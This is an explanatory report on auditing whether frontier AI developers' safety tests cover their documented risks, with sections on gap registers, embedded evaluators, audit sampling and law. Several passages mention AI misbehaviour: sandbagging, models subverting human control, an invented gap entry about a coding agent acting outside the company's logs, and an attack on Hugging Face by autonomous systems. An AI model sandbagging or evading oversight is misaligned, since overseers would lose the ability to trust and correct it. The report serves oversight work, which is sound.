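OpenAI has added *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, to its Preparedness Framework as a "research category". This status is lower than that of the tracked categories in the table, so a bad result doesn't move the model to a level such as High. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI tested GPT-5 for sandbagging and reported the result. An auditor who used only the tracked categories would find this test but no risk to link it to.

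Google DeepMind's framework now also covers manipulation and misalignment. The company already had misalignment tests when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, so there was already evidence on part of the new material when it was added. The winter comparison lists no manipulation test for that model, though none of its four headings is specific to manipulation. Readers can check the first system card after a framework change to see whether a test came with the new risk.

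### Four reasons for an empty cell

When an outsider finds no test result for a documented risk, the developer may not have run a test, or it may have run one and not published the result. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that poor disclosure and poor practice are hard to tell apart in its own index.

Developers disclosed internal safety results for 5 of the 30 agents, or 17%. They may have tested anywhere from 17% to 100% of the agents internally, and nothing in the Index narrows that range.

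| Reason | Example | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Not tested | Chemical risk for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gap in testing |
| Tested but unpublished | Weapons tests of Llama 4, which Meta mentions without giving the scope or method | Gap in publication; ask for the result |
| Withheld for security | A marked redaction in a risk report | Gap in publication, with a reason; ask who has seen the full text |
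| Carried over from an earlier or related model | A language model's results used for an agent built on it | Indirect evidence; record both versions |

A developer that has not published a test result may still do so later. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments. It published the system card later, when it released the model. Until then, an auditor would have known OpenAI's conclusion but could not have checked it against the card.

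Security is a legitimate reason to withhold details, especially of tests that describe how to make a weapon, but auditors should read such explanations closely. Google left two RE-Bench tasks out of its evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Pro because of "security concerns" about giving the model internet access. Google didn't run these tasks, so the right entry is "not tested", with the reason beside it, although the phrase "security concerns" could suggest that Google ran them and withheld the results. By contrast, OpenAI did test GPT-5 on tacit laboratory knowledge, but the questions aren't public, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

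Results carried over from another model are the hardest of the four to spot. OpenAI documents some models in an addendum to an older system card. Examples include *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, and *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model aimed at the life sciences. The second addendum's contents page lists eight tests under biological and chemical risk and none under cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. For those two areas, OpenAI may have relied on another model's results, argued in writing that new tests were unnecessary, or made no assessment at all. An auditor should check the text beneath headings like these before recording a gap.

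Tests can also change after publication. In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) noted in the change log of its GPT-6 Astra card that it had updated some alignment evaluations and added results for the new versions. Two people could therefore quote the card accurately but give different figures, if one saved it on its first day and the other read it a month later.

Capability results carry over between versions more safely than safeguard results. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment of several variants that shared one underlying model but had different safeguards. One benchmark used requests for help evading the screening meant to stop people from ordering dangerous DNA. An early variant, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every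 request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. The correct matrix entry for this risk could therefore have been "rarely refuses" or "always refuses" for the same underlying model, depending on which variant was tested and in which week.

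## Auditing for coverage gaps

A developer that fills in its own traceability matrix has an incentive to mark doubtful cells as covered. In an audit, someone else decides what counts. Published work on AI audits seldom addresses whether the tests cover the risks. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents for *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* and kept 58 about audits that look beyond the model, at how an AI system's parts interact with each other and with their surroundings. These audits aim to measure 33 qualities. Technical performance appears in 69% of the documents, but completeness in only five (8.6%).

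Even "completeness" has several meanings in those five. Sometimes it means that a model's input data include all the categories it needs, and sometimes that the audit covers the full range of settings in which people use the system. Nearly two thirds of the 58 documents propose a method instead of applying an existing one, so auditors have few worked examples to copy. The search dates from November 2024, and newer audits may do better.

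### The steps of an audit

The auditor first settles which documents supply the risks, which model is being audited, and what standard a link between a risk and a test must meet. If any of these can change later, an awkward finding can disappear without anyone addressing it.

The record of the model should include its safeguards and stage of development as well as its name. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that testers who saw only the finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, because it arose much earlier in development. If a risk can cause harm before release, testing only the released version leaves part of that risk uncovered.

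The next step is forward tracing. The auditor, not the developer, draws a sample of risks from the frozen list, looks for tests that cover each one and reads some of the test items. Sampling risks as well as links is important because a risk with no link would never appear in a sample of links.

The auditor also checks that each test examined the right thing. Davis and colleagues explain that in aerospace, a fault in the whole system calls for evidence from the whole system. One audit they reviewed was presented as an assessment of systems that diagnose melanoma, but it measured only the model's own accuracy.

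Backward tracing starts from incidents and from the unlinked tests described earlier. For each incident, the auditor asks which risk it belongs to, whether that risk had a test, and whether a model that caused the incident would have failed the test. Suppose a customer-service agent sends one person's support ticket to another. If the developer's only privacy test looked for memorised data, the auditor would record that the privacy risk had a test, but that the test didn't cover this way of leaking data.

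The auditor then reruns some of the tests. If a system card reports 10 harmful answers to 500 prompts and the auditor gets 14, the difference is ordinary variation between runs. If the auditor gets 22, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in 20. The auditor should then look for a difference in the model version, the filters or the scoring before suggesting that the card is wrong.

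An auditor can find tests that the developer has dropped by comparing the new system card with the previous one. The comparison has to be row by row, because a developer that replaces its test for insults with one for emotional dependence still covers the same number of risks. Dropping a test is sometimes justified, for instance when every recent model gets a perfect score, and the auditor can record that reason. This step is meant to catch changes like the reduction in Meta's bias reporting between Llama 2 and Llama 4.

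Finally, the auditor classifies each finding and shows it to the developer, who may know of a test the auditor missed. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. One safeguard is to publish both the original and revised reviews, as METR (2026) did for the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR's revised review anticipated changes to Anthropic's text, and an appendix covered the differences.

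### How many links to check

Checking every link in a large matrix may take too long, but an auditor can check a random sample to set an upper limit on the share of faulty links. If a sample of 60 has no faults, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most about 5% of all the links are faulty, because $(1-0.049)^{60}$ is about 0.05. The limit rises quickly if the sample has faults.

| Faulty links among the 60 | Upper limit on the fault rate (95% confidence) |
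|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 3 | 12.4% |

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every faulty link. If the auditor misses a quarter of them, the limit for a clean sample rises from 4.9% to about 6.5%. Planting a few links known to be wrong in the sample gives an estimate of this miss rate. A faulty link is also a reason to check the other links to the same benchmark, since the person or model that misread the benchmark has probably linked it to other risks too.

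A 5% fault rate may be tolerable across the whole matrix, but auditors can infer little from it about the most severe risks. Suppose 12 of the matrix's 300 links belong to those risks. If one of the 12 is faulty, a random sample of 60 links has an 80% chance of missing it. The sample also has a 6.5% chance of containing none of the 12, so a sample with no faults can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that all 12 are faulty.

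The auditor should check all 12 and draw the 60 from the remaining 288. This takes 72 checks instead of 60, and the result for the severe risks no longer depends on luck. Forward tracing should likewise include every severe risk and sample only the rest.

### Five kinds of finding

The five types of fault described earlier in FDA submissions apply well to AI with a little adaptation. The first, second and fourth examples below come from cases in earlier sections, and the third and fifth are invented.

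| Fault | Meaning in an AI audit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing path | A whole type of connection is absent | Anthropic ran cyber tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its policy had no cyber threshold to compare the results with |
| Missing link | One risk lacks a test, although similar risks have one | Claude Sonnet 4.5 had tests for biological risk but none for chemical risk |
| Redundant link | One connection appears twice | "Cyber offence" and "help with hacking" are the same harm, link to the same 40 tasks and count as two covered risks |
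| Inconsistent link | Two records of the same connection disagree | One entry states that GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refuses requests to evade DNA screening, another that it always does, and neither names the variant |
| Wrong level of detail | The link is too broad to check | "Loss of control" links to an entire chapter of a system card |

Auditors should usually address missing paths first, because one decision by the developer, such as setting a cyber threshold, can repair many links at once. A missing link needs a new test or a reason for not having one. The other three faults may require only better records, though removing a redundant link can lower the coverage rate. An auditor who finds none of the five faults should probably doubt the audit's results, because all seven safety-critical projects that Rempel and colleagues examined in 2014 fell short of their guidelines.

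Some disagreements fit none of these types because every link is intact. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns models that Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The risk, the evidence and the threshold all existed, and the dispute was about what the evidence showed. An auditor should record this as a disputed verdict, because calling it a coverage gap would suggest that more tests would resolve it.

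### What each level of access allows

Only a developer's internal information can show whether it ran no test or ran one without publishing it. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, sort this information into four kinds: structural (such as safety policies), procedural (such as internal reports), operational (such as staff interviews and incident records) and technical (such as logs and code). The table applies these categories to a coverage audit.

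| Access | What the auditor can check | What a risk without a test means |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Whether the developer names a risk and reports a result | No published test |
| The released model | Whether public tests give the reported results | No published test, though the auditor may be able to write one |
| Internal reports, incident records and interviews | Unpublished tests, internal thresholds, reasons for dropping a test | No test that staff mention or reports describe |
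| Test logs, code and monitoring records | Which version each test ran on, how often, and whether the developer reported every run | No test ran, provided the logs are complete |

The last row is for detecting selective reporting, which no public document would reveal. A developer could run a test five times with different settings and publish only the most reassuring result. The matrix would link correctly to a real result, and only the logs would show the other four runs.

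The completeness of the logs is a large assumption, and Brundage and colleagues built their proposal around how much an auditor has to take on trust. They define four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 matches the best of current practice, and they recommend it as the baseline for the most capable AI. Level 2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the organisation as a whole. Auditors cannot rule out deception by the company that would materially change the result until Level 4. Brundage and colleagues consider Levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

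For now, auditors must rely partly on a developer's honesty to conclude that it never ran a test, but not to conclude that it published none. An audit of public documents is therefore more useful than its low level suggests, at least for showing that evidence is missing from the public record. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to include its assumptions and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold, much as Srivastava's rules invalidate evidence after a major change to the model.

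### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies began letting outside evaluators work on their premises in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR staff have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it also decides whether a passage falls into one.

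METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Redactions mattered much less in a pilot earlier that year with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

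OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the agreed scopes at length. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) add details of each assessor's agreement. The last column of the table compares each scope with the audit steps above.

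| Assessor at OpenAI | Agreed subject | Closest audit step |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether their reasoning would give them away | Forward tracing for one risk |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs by studying the model's internals | None |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests may have missed | Backward tracing |
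| Transluce | The scope and quality of tests for problems such as deception and manipulation | Forward tracing for alignment |

A full coverage audit would start from every risk OpenAI says it tracks, and none of these scopes is that broad. The first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so they will probably reveal little about whether the company's tests for biological weapons risks are adequate.

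Transluce comes closest, because "scope" roughly means coverage. But its staff will review only selected evaluations. To calculate a coverage rate, they would need the whole set, or at least a list of it, since a test missing from the selection might exist elsewhere in the company. They can ask for more access and will publicly report any requests OpenAI declined, which should help readers judge how much this affected the result. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December 2026, and the two organisations plan to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027.

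OpenAI's conditions on publication differ from Anthropic's. OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the full report. However, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public wouldn't learn of a gap in the testing of such a model, though the committee would.

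Apollo's terms allow redactions for confidentiality, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. They also limit how its six evaluators can use what they hear in conversations. For example, if an OpenAI employee tells them that the company dropped a test, they can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, they can say that it declined.

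NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls well short of the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to staff not on the pre-approved list.

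For a coverage audit, the restriction on interviews probably matters more than the lack of Slack. An auditor can get a list of tests from documents, but the reason a test disappeared may never have been written down, and the person who ran the test would know it.

### When the developer writes the list

When an auditor checks a developer's tests only against the risks the developer has documented, the developer has a reason to document fewer, because any risk it documents before it has a test counts as a gap. The coverage rate creates the same incentive.

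The best remedy is to audit against an outside list as well as the company's own. A company then gains nothing by leaving a risk off its list, because the auditor counts it anyway. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors both to verify a company's own claims and to judge its practices against regulations and industry best practice. They propose four categories of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and "emergent social phenomena", such as addiction to AI. An audit of OpenAI against the three tracked categories in its Preparedness Framework would not cover addiction. An auditor using the four proposed categories would at least have to look for a test for it.

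Developers can fairly object that they never agreed to the outside list, and that parts of it may not apply to their product. The auditor should therefore choose the list before the audit begins, let the developer argue that an entry doesn't apply, and record the argument. The auditor should also keep the results for the two lists separate, since they measure different things.

Incident records can reveal failures too new for any published taxonomy, and a developer can't easily argue that a failure is irrelevant when it has already happened. But these records include only harms that somebody noticed and reported, and nobody should wait for an incident involving a biological weapon before asking for a test. In addition to the completeness checks described earlier, a careful auditor needs both an outside list, which works better for rare catastrophes, and incident records, which work better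 for the everyday failures of products in use.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies seldom make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

This objection is strong against any auditor who gives a verdict on loss of control. It is weaker against a coverage audit, which checks whether a test exists, what it measures, and whether the developer ran it on the model in question. An auditor can check these things even when the test is poor. But the objection is another reason to treat an audit with no findings as weak evidence of safety.

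### Cost and independence

The amount of work depends mainly on how many tests the auditor reruns. If checking a link takes half an hour, the 72 links in the example take 36 hours, or about a week for one person. Rerunning tests of dangerous capabilities costs much more. Gomez and colleagues rate audits of the model as high in cost, because they need scarce specialists and dedicated equipment, and high in disruption, because they can delay a release. They rate audits of the surrounding systems as medium on both and audits of governance as low. Much of a coverage audit is reading policies, reports and records, so it should cost less than a new round of model tests.

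Model audits also go out of date fastest. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover about one release in three. A full audit every year, with a shorter check at each release for dropped tests and new risks, seems a reasonable compromise.

An internal audit team could do the regular checks. Its members work for the company but report to the board, which gives them some independence from the managers who decide on releases. They would normally have access to unpublished tests, and sensitive details could stay within the company. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed team, in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists. They acknowledge that in-house and mixed teams face more doubts about their independence than a fully external one.

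Someone called an "auditor" may not be independent. Fewer than half of the 58 documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed use the word, and those that do usually leave out the auditor's position, qualifications and skills. Developers of the audited system take part in 46.6% of the audits. Their knowledge is often necessary, but someone else has to decide whether a test covers a documented risk.

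Outside evaluators depend on developers too, even when developers pay them no fee. METR relies on donations, but AI companies have also given it access to their models and the free tokens it needs for its research. OpenAI isn't paying Transluce for the pilot, but it covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

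Developers also choose their evaluators and negotiate the terms. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), two people familiar with the talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. The fear has some basis, but to judge the risk, an evaluator may need the information a company most wants to protect. An evaluator who pushes too hard may also not be invited back.

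Brundage and colleagues propose that evaluators disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient evaluator, and wait for a period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also call for paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who know these problems first-hand but also stand to benefit if auditing grows.

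A coverage audit is easier to protect from this pressure than most evaluations, because an outsider can repeat much of it. The company's internal auditors could maintain the matrix and collect the evidence. An outside body that the company doesn't pay could choose the outside list, draw the random sample and decide the disputed links. If that body publishes the linking rule and every link based on public documents, a university group or a journalist can check those links without the company's help.

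## Reporting the gaps

A report can still hide a gap that an auditor has confirmed. "We found no evidence that the model evades human oversight" is true whether 500 tests came back clean or nobody ran any, and most readers will assume that tests were run. *From Claim to Check* (2026) tried to validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers, using only the information released alongside each claim, and could directly verify 21%. Ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and missing access were among the main obstacles.

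Under *Report Content*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's auditing standards, auditors should explain how the items they tested relate to the whole population, and any significant limitations of their evidence. In a coverage audit, the population is the list of documented risks. A report on the fictional developer with 12 risks would therefore open its results with "Five of the 12 documented risks have a result for this model" and name the other seven before giving any scores.

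For each gap, the report needs a sentence that readers can't mistake for a good result, such as "Nobody tested whether the model avoids the company's activity logs, and the company has no estimate of how often it would." The sentence belongs in the summary, because few people will find it in an appendix to a long system card.

### One entry in a gap register

The details go in the gap register. The example entry below is for R3, evasion of human oversight, which had no test for any of its four mechanisms. Each mechanism gets its own entry because the company may close one gap long before the others. Everything in this example is invented.

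| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | G-07, for risk R3, mechanism 2 |
| Risk as documented | "Evades human oversight", safety framework version 2.1, page 9 |
| Mechanism | While working as a coding agent, the model acts in ways that the company's logs don't record |
| Model | Released version with production safeguards, November 2026 |
| Kind of gap | Not tested |
| Reason | Public sabotage tests use simulated logs; a test with the company's own logging software needs about three months of engineering |
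| Last search for a test | November 20, 2026: two registries, 40 agent benchmarks and the internal test list |
| Other evidence | Inspection: the agent's account can't edit or delete logs. Monitoring: no known case in six weeks of staff use |
| Estimate of the risk | None |
| Interim measure | The agent can't open a network connection without staff approval |
| Owner | Head of agent safety |
| Next review | March 1, 2027, or earlier if the agent gets a new tool or the model changes substantially |
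| Closes when | A test meets the "run on release" standard, with its threshold set beforehand |
| Publication | Full entry |

The reason given for a gap has to be specific enough for somebody to dispute. "Out of scope" and "not yet mature" are too vague. Given a specific reason, a specialist could reply that one of the public tests would work with small changes, and the company would then have to run it or explain why not.

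A company that has run no trials can't rule out any failure rate, so the right entry under "estimate" is "none", though companies will be tempted to put something reassuring. In R-BED, Srivastava requires assessors to record the risk that remains after safeguards as an upper bound or an explicit abstention, and never to leave it at zero by default.

The six weeks of monitoring don't change this. If the agent can act without leaving a trace in the logs, staff who read them won't notice. The inspection is better evidence, but it only rules out tampering with existing records.

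The entry gives the date of the last search because somebody may have published a suitable test since. Srivastava's evidence records have a review date and a list of events that trigger reassessment, and both suit a gap register. If the review date passes without action, the entry should show as overdue. The closing condition prevents the company from closing the entry with a loosely related test.

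### Where existing formats put an absent test

Developers may prefer to adapt a format they already know. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for reporting the context of an evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines published test results in a public database. R-BED records the evidence for deploying a particular system. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use.

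| Format | What each record describes | How a risk that nobody tested appears |
|---|---|---|
| Audit Cards | One evaluation | As a limitation, if the auditor mentions it |
| Evaluation Cards | One model's result on one benchmark | As an empty cell if a benchmark exists, otherwise not at all |
| R-BED | One claim about a system | As an "unresolved" claim |
| Safety case | The whole argument for one system | As a claim with no evidence beneath it |

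An Audit Card covers who carried out the evaluation, what they examined and how, what access they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. It must also include justifications, assumptions and limitations. Staufer and colleagues scored published evaluation reports on these items, from 0 for no information to 2 for a thorough account. The first version of their paper surveyed 20 reports, and the second surveyed 24. Of the first 20, 18 acknowledged limitations, though usually in general terms. Seven described the auditors' access or other resources, and three detailed how the organisation selected evaluators or handled conflicts of interest. None stated what would make its findings obsolete.

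Under one of their scoring rules, a report that nobody reviewed still gets the full 2 points for the review item if its writers disclose this and justify it. The same rule could reward a developer for properly explaining a missing test, as long as the points measure the quality of reporting and don't count towards the coverage rate. But an Audit Card describes an evaluation that took place, so a risk that nobody evaluated has no card of its own.

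Evaluation Cards come closer. The EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind the database, sets out its principles in *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*. One is that if a developer has not published a score, the cell is left empty rather than estimated. Another is "Gaps are data". The paper applies the format to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 reported results.

| Measure of completeness | Result |
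|---|---|
| Results that lack at least one setting needed to rerun the test | 96.5% |
| Documentation fields filled in for the median benchmark | 10.7% |
| Pairs of model and benchmark that only one party has reported on | 98.2% |

The 96.5% is striking because a record for an ordinary benchmark needs only two settings: the maximum length of the answer and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. On 180 pairs that both a developer and an outsider had reported, developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while outsiders' contained 16.6% on average. However, much of the data comes from leaderboards and automatic converters, so some settings may be in the original documents but missing from the database.

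In November 2026, the database's live page, EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, had 134,652 results, and 78% of them omitted at least one item of the set-up. The drop from 96.5% could reflect better reporting, but it could also be due to new data sources or a different list of items.

The main weakness of Evaluation Cards for a coverage audit is that they start from benchmarks. If nobody has published a model's result on an existing test of harmful agent behaviour, a reader can see the empty cell. Cascading failures in live systems have no benchmark and therefore no cell, so a reader can't see that gap. The database labels some benchmarks by risk, but it takes the labels from automatically generated records that only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have. An auditor could therefore rearrange the results by risk for only about a third of the benchmarks.

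R-BED starts from claims, so a claim gets a status even if nobody has tested it. The status is supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable, and "not applicable" needs a written justification. A claim is unresolved if nobody ran a test or the test was too small. For example, 300 trials without a failure leave a claim unresolved if the threshold is a failure rate of 0.1%.

If a claim about a severe or irreversible harm is unresolved, the company can't approve full deployment. It can approve restricted use only if a safeguard outside the model stops the harm from reaching people and there is evidence that the safeguard works. Limiting the release to a small share of users isn't enough. Under these rules, the fictional company couldn't have fully released its coding agent, and the staff approval in entry G-07 would help only if somebody had tested it.

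In a safety case, the author breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until each rests on evidence. "Staff would notice if the agent evaded oversight" might rest on three claims: the logs record everything the agent does, staff read them, and staff recognise problems. If no test supports the first claim, a reader can see that the broad claim is unsupported too. The other formats show this less directly. But the author chooses the claims, and if they leave out the one about the logs, readers can't see from the argument that a test is missing.

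OpenAI adopted safety cases in November 2026 and announced them in *Managing frontier AI risk*, along with a required review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. How much this helps outsiders will depend on whether OpenAI publishes the unsupported claims as well as the supported ones.

### What the law requires

No law in the EU, California or New York clearly requires a developer to explain, for each risk, why it did not run a test. The EU comes closest, because its Code of Practice requires the developer to run the test.

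The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that what this means in practice is unclear. The Code's Safety and Security chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, is more specific and requires signatories to evaluate the model for every systemic risk they identify, using state-of-the-art methods and some open-ended testing. A signatory that identifies a risk but doesn't test for it departs from the Code, even if it explains why. Signatories needn't repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, so they may be able to carry over results from another version of the model.

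Several of the Code's reporting duties would reveal a gap, but none requires a list of untested mechanisms. Before release, the developer sends the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, a Model Report with all relevant evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. In the report, the developer must justify why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. If no independent outsider took part in the evaluations, the developer must justify that too. At least once a year, the developer must also assess its own framework, including any failures to follow it and the reasons for them. This assessment would include any promised test that never took place.

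The Code also requires measurable capability tiers for each of its four default risks, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Anthropic has signed the Code, so it must give the AI Office a measurable tier for cyber offence even though its public policy has no cyber threshold.

The public may never see any of this, because the developer publishes only a summary of the Model Report, and only where necessary. The AI Office gets the full report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The Code is also voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among its signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply with the Act in some other way.

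The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, according to the timetable in Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). They include the power to request information, get access to models and recall them. Enforcement starts in 2027 for models that were already on the market when the rules took effect in August 2025, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. In December 2026, the Commission can therefore take action over a missing evaluation of a newer model, but not yet of an older one.

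California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under the framework, the results, and the extent of outside involvement. A developer that skips an assessment has nothing to summarise and no separate duty to explain why. But if it committed to the assessment in its framework, skipping it is a violation with a penalty of up to $1 million, which gives developers a reason to commit to less. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Most of the fictional developer's 12 risks would fall outside this definition.

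The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have made developers record their tests in enough detail for others to replicate them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing on amendments that bring it close to California's law. It is due to apply from January 1, 2027, and it probably won't require developers to explain why they left a risk untested either.

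A developer could meet much of this with one set of documents. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical company, draws mainly on the EU Code and to a lesser extent on SB 53. A gap register would fit as an annex to such a framework, though for now it would be voluntary.

### The cost of candour

Publishing a register, like publishing a coverage rate, could put the company that documents its risks most carefully at a disadvantage. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, raised the related concern in its 2024 report on AI accountability that pressure on firms to open their internal evaluations to outsiders may discourage rigorous self-examination. Engineers who expect a journalist or a plaintiff's lawyer to read the register may write fewer entries.

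Auditing against a fixed outside list also exposes untested risks that a company left off its own list. Those gaps have no stated reason, owner or review date, so the company looks worse than one that declared them.

This works less well for mechanisms, because outside lists seldom go into that much detail. A company that divides personal data leakage into four mechanisms and admits that two are untested will still look worse than a company with one row marked "tested". A regulator or standards body could define the mechanisms for a few severe risks. For the others, the report can print the number of mechanisms examined beside the number of gaps, so that readers can tell a risk with no known gaps from one that nobody has divided into mechanisms.

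Under the EU Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Regulators could extend this principle to gaps by treating a gap that the developer declared, with a reason and a date, more leniently than one that an auditor discovered. Keeping a register would still have a real drawback, because leniency from regulators wouldn't protect the company in a private lawsuit, where a dated entry could show that it knew about the problem.

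A company could protect frank discussion by keeping a working register for its engineers and publishing the entries still open at each release. An outside auditor would compare the published list with the register and report how many entries the company had left out.

### What attackers could learn

The other objection is that attackers can use a list of untested weaknesses to decide where to look. The risk depends on the entry. Reporting that nobody tested the model for help with radiological weapons reveals little, because anyone with access to the model can already ask it for that help. It is riskier to report that nobody tested the filter on requests in Welsh, because that suggests what to try first.

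The company can usually publish the risk and move the mechanism to a confidential annex for regulators. Brundage and colleagues accept that many safety and security details are "legitimately confidential" and propose giving auditors secure access to them. The public entry would keep its identifier, severity, owner and review date, and note that the company has withheld the mechanism for security reasons. The report should give the total, such as "three of 14 entries withheld in part", since a company could otherwise move every embarrassing gap into the annex.

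SB 53 already has a rule of this kind. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

A delay may be enough when the company can fix the weakness soon. Under the EU Code, a developer that gives independent evaluators access can use its disclosure rules to delay their publications by no more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk. The same limit would suit an untested filter that the company can check within a few weeks. It suits G-07 less well, because that test needs three months of engineering. For G-07, the company should disclose straight away that nobody has tested the mechanism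 and hold back only details that would help someone exploit it.

Neither a delay nor an annex works if the company alone decides what is dangerous to reveal. The redaction terms for embedded evaluators have the same problem. The regulator, or an outside auditor with access to the annex, should read every withheld entry and publish how many had a convincing security reason.
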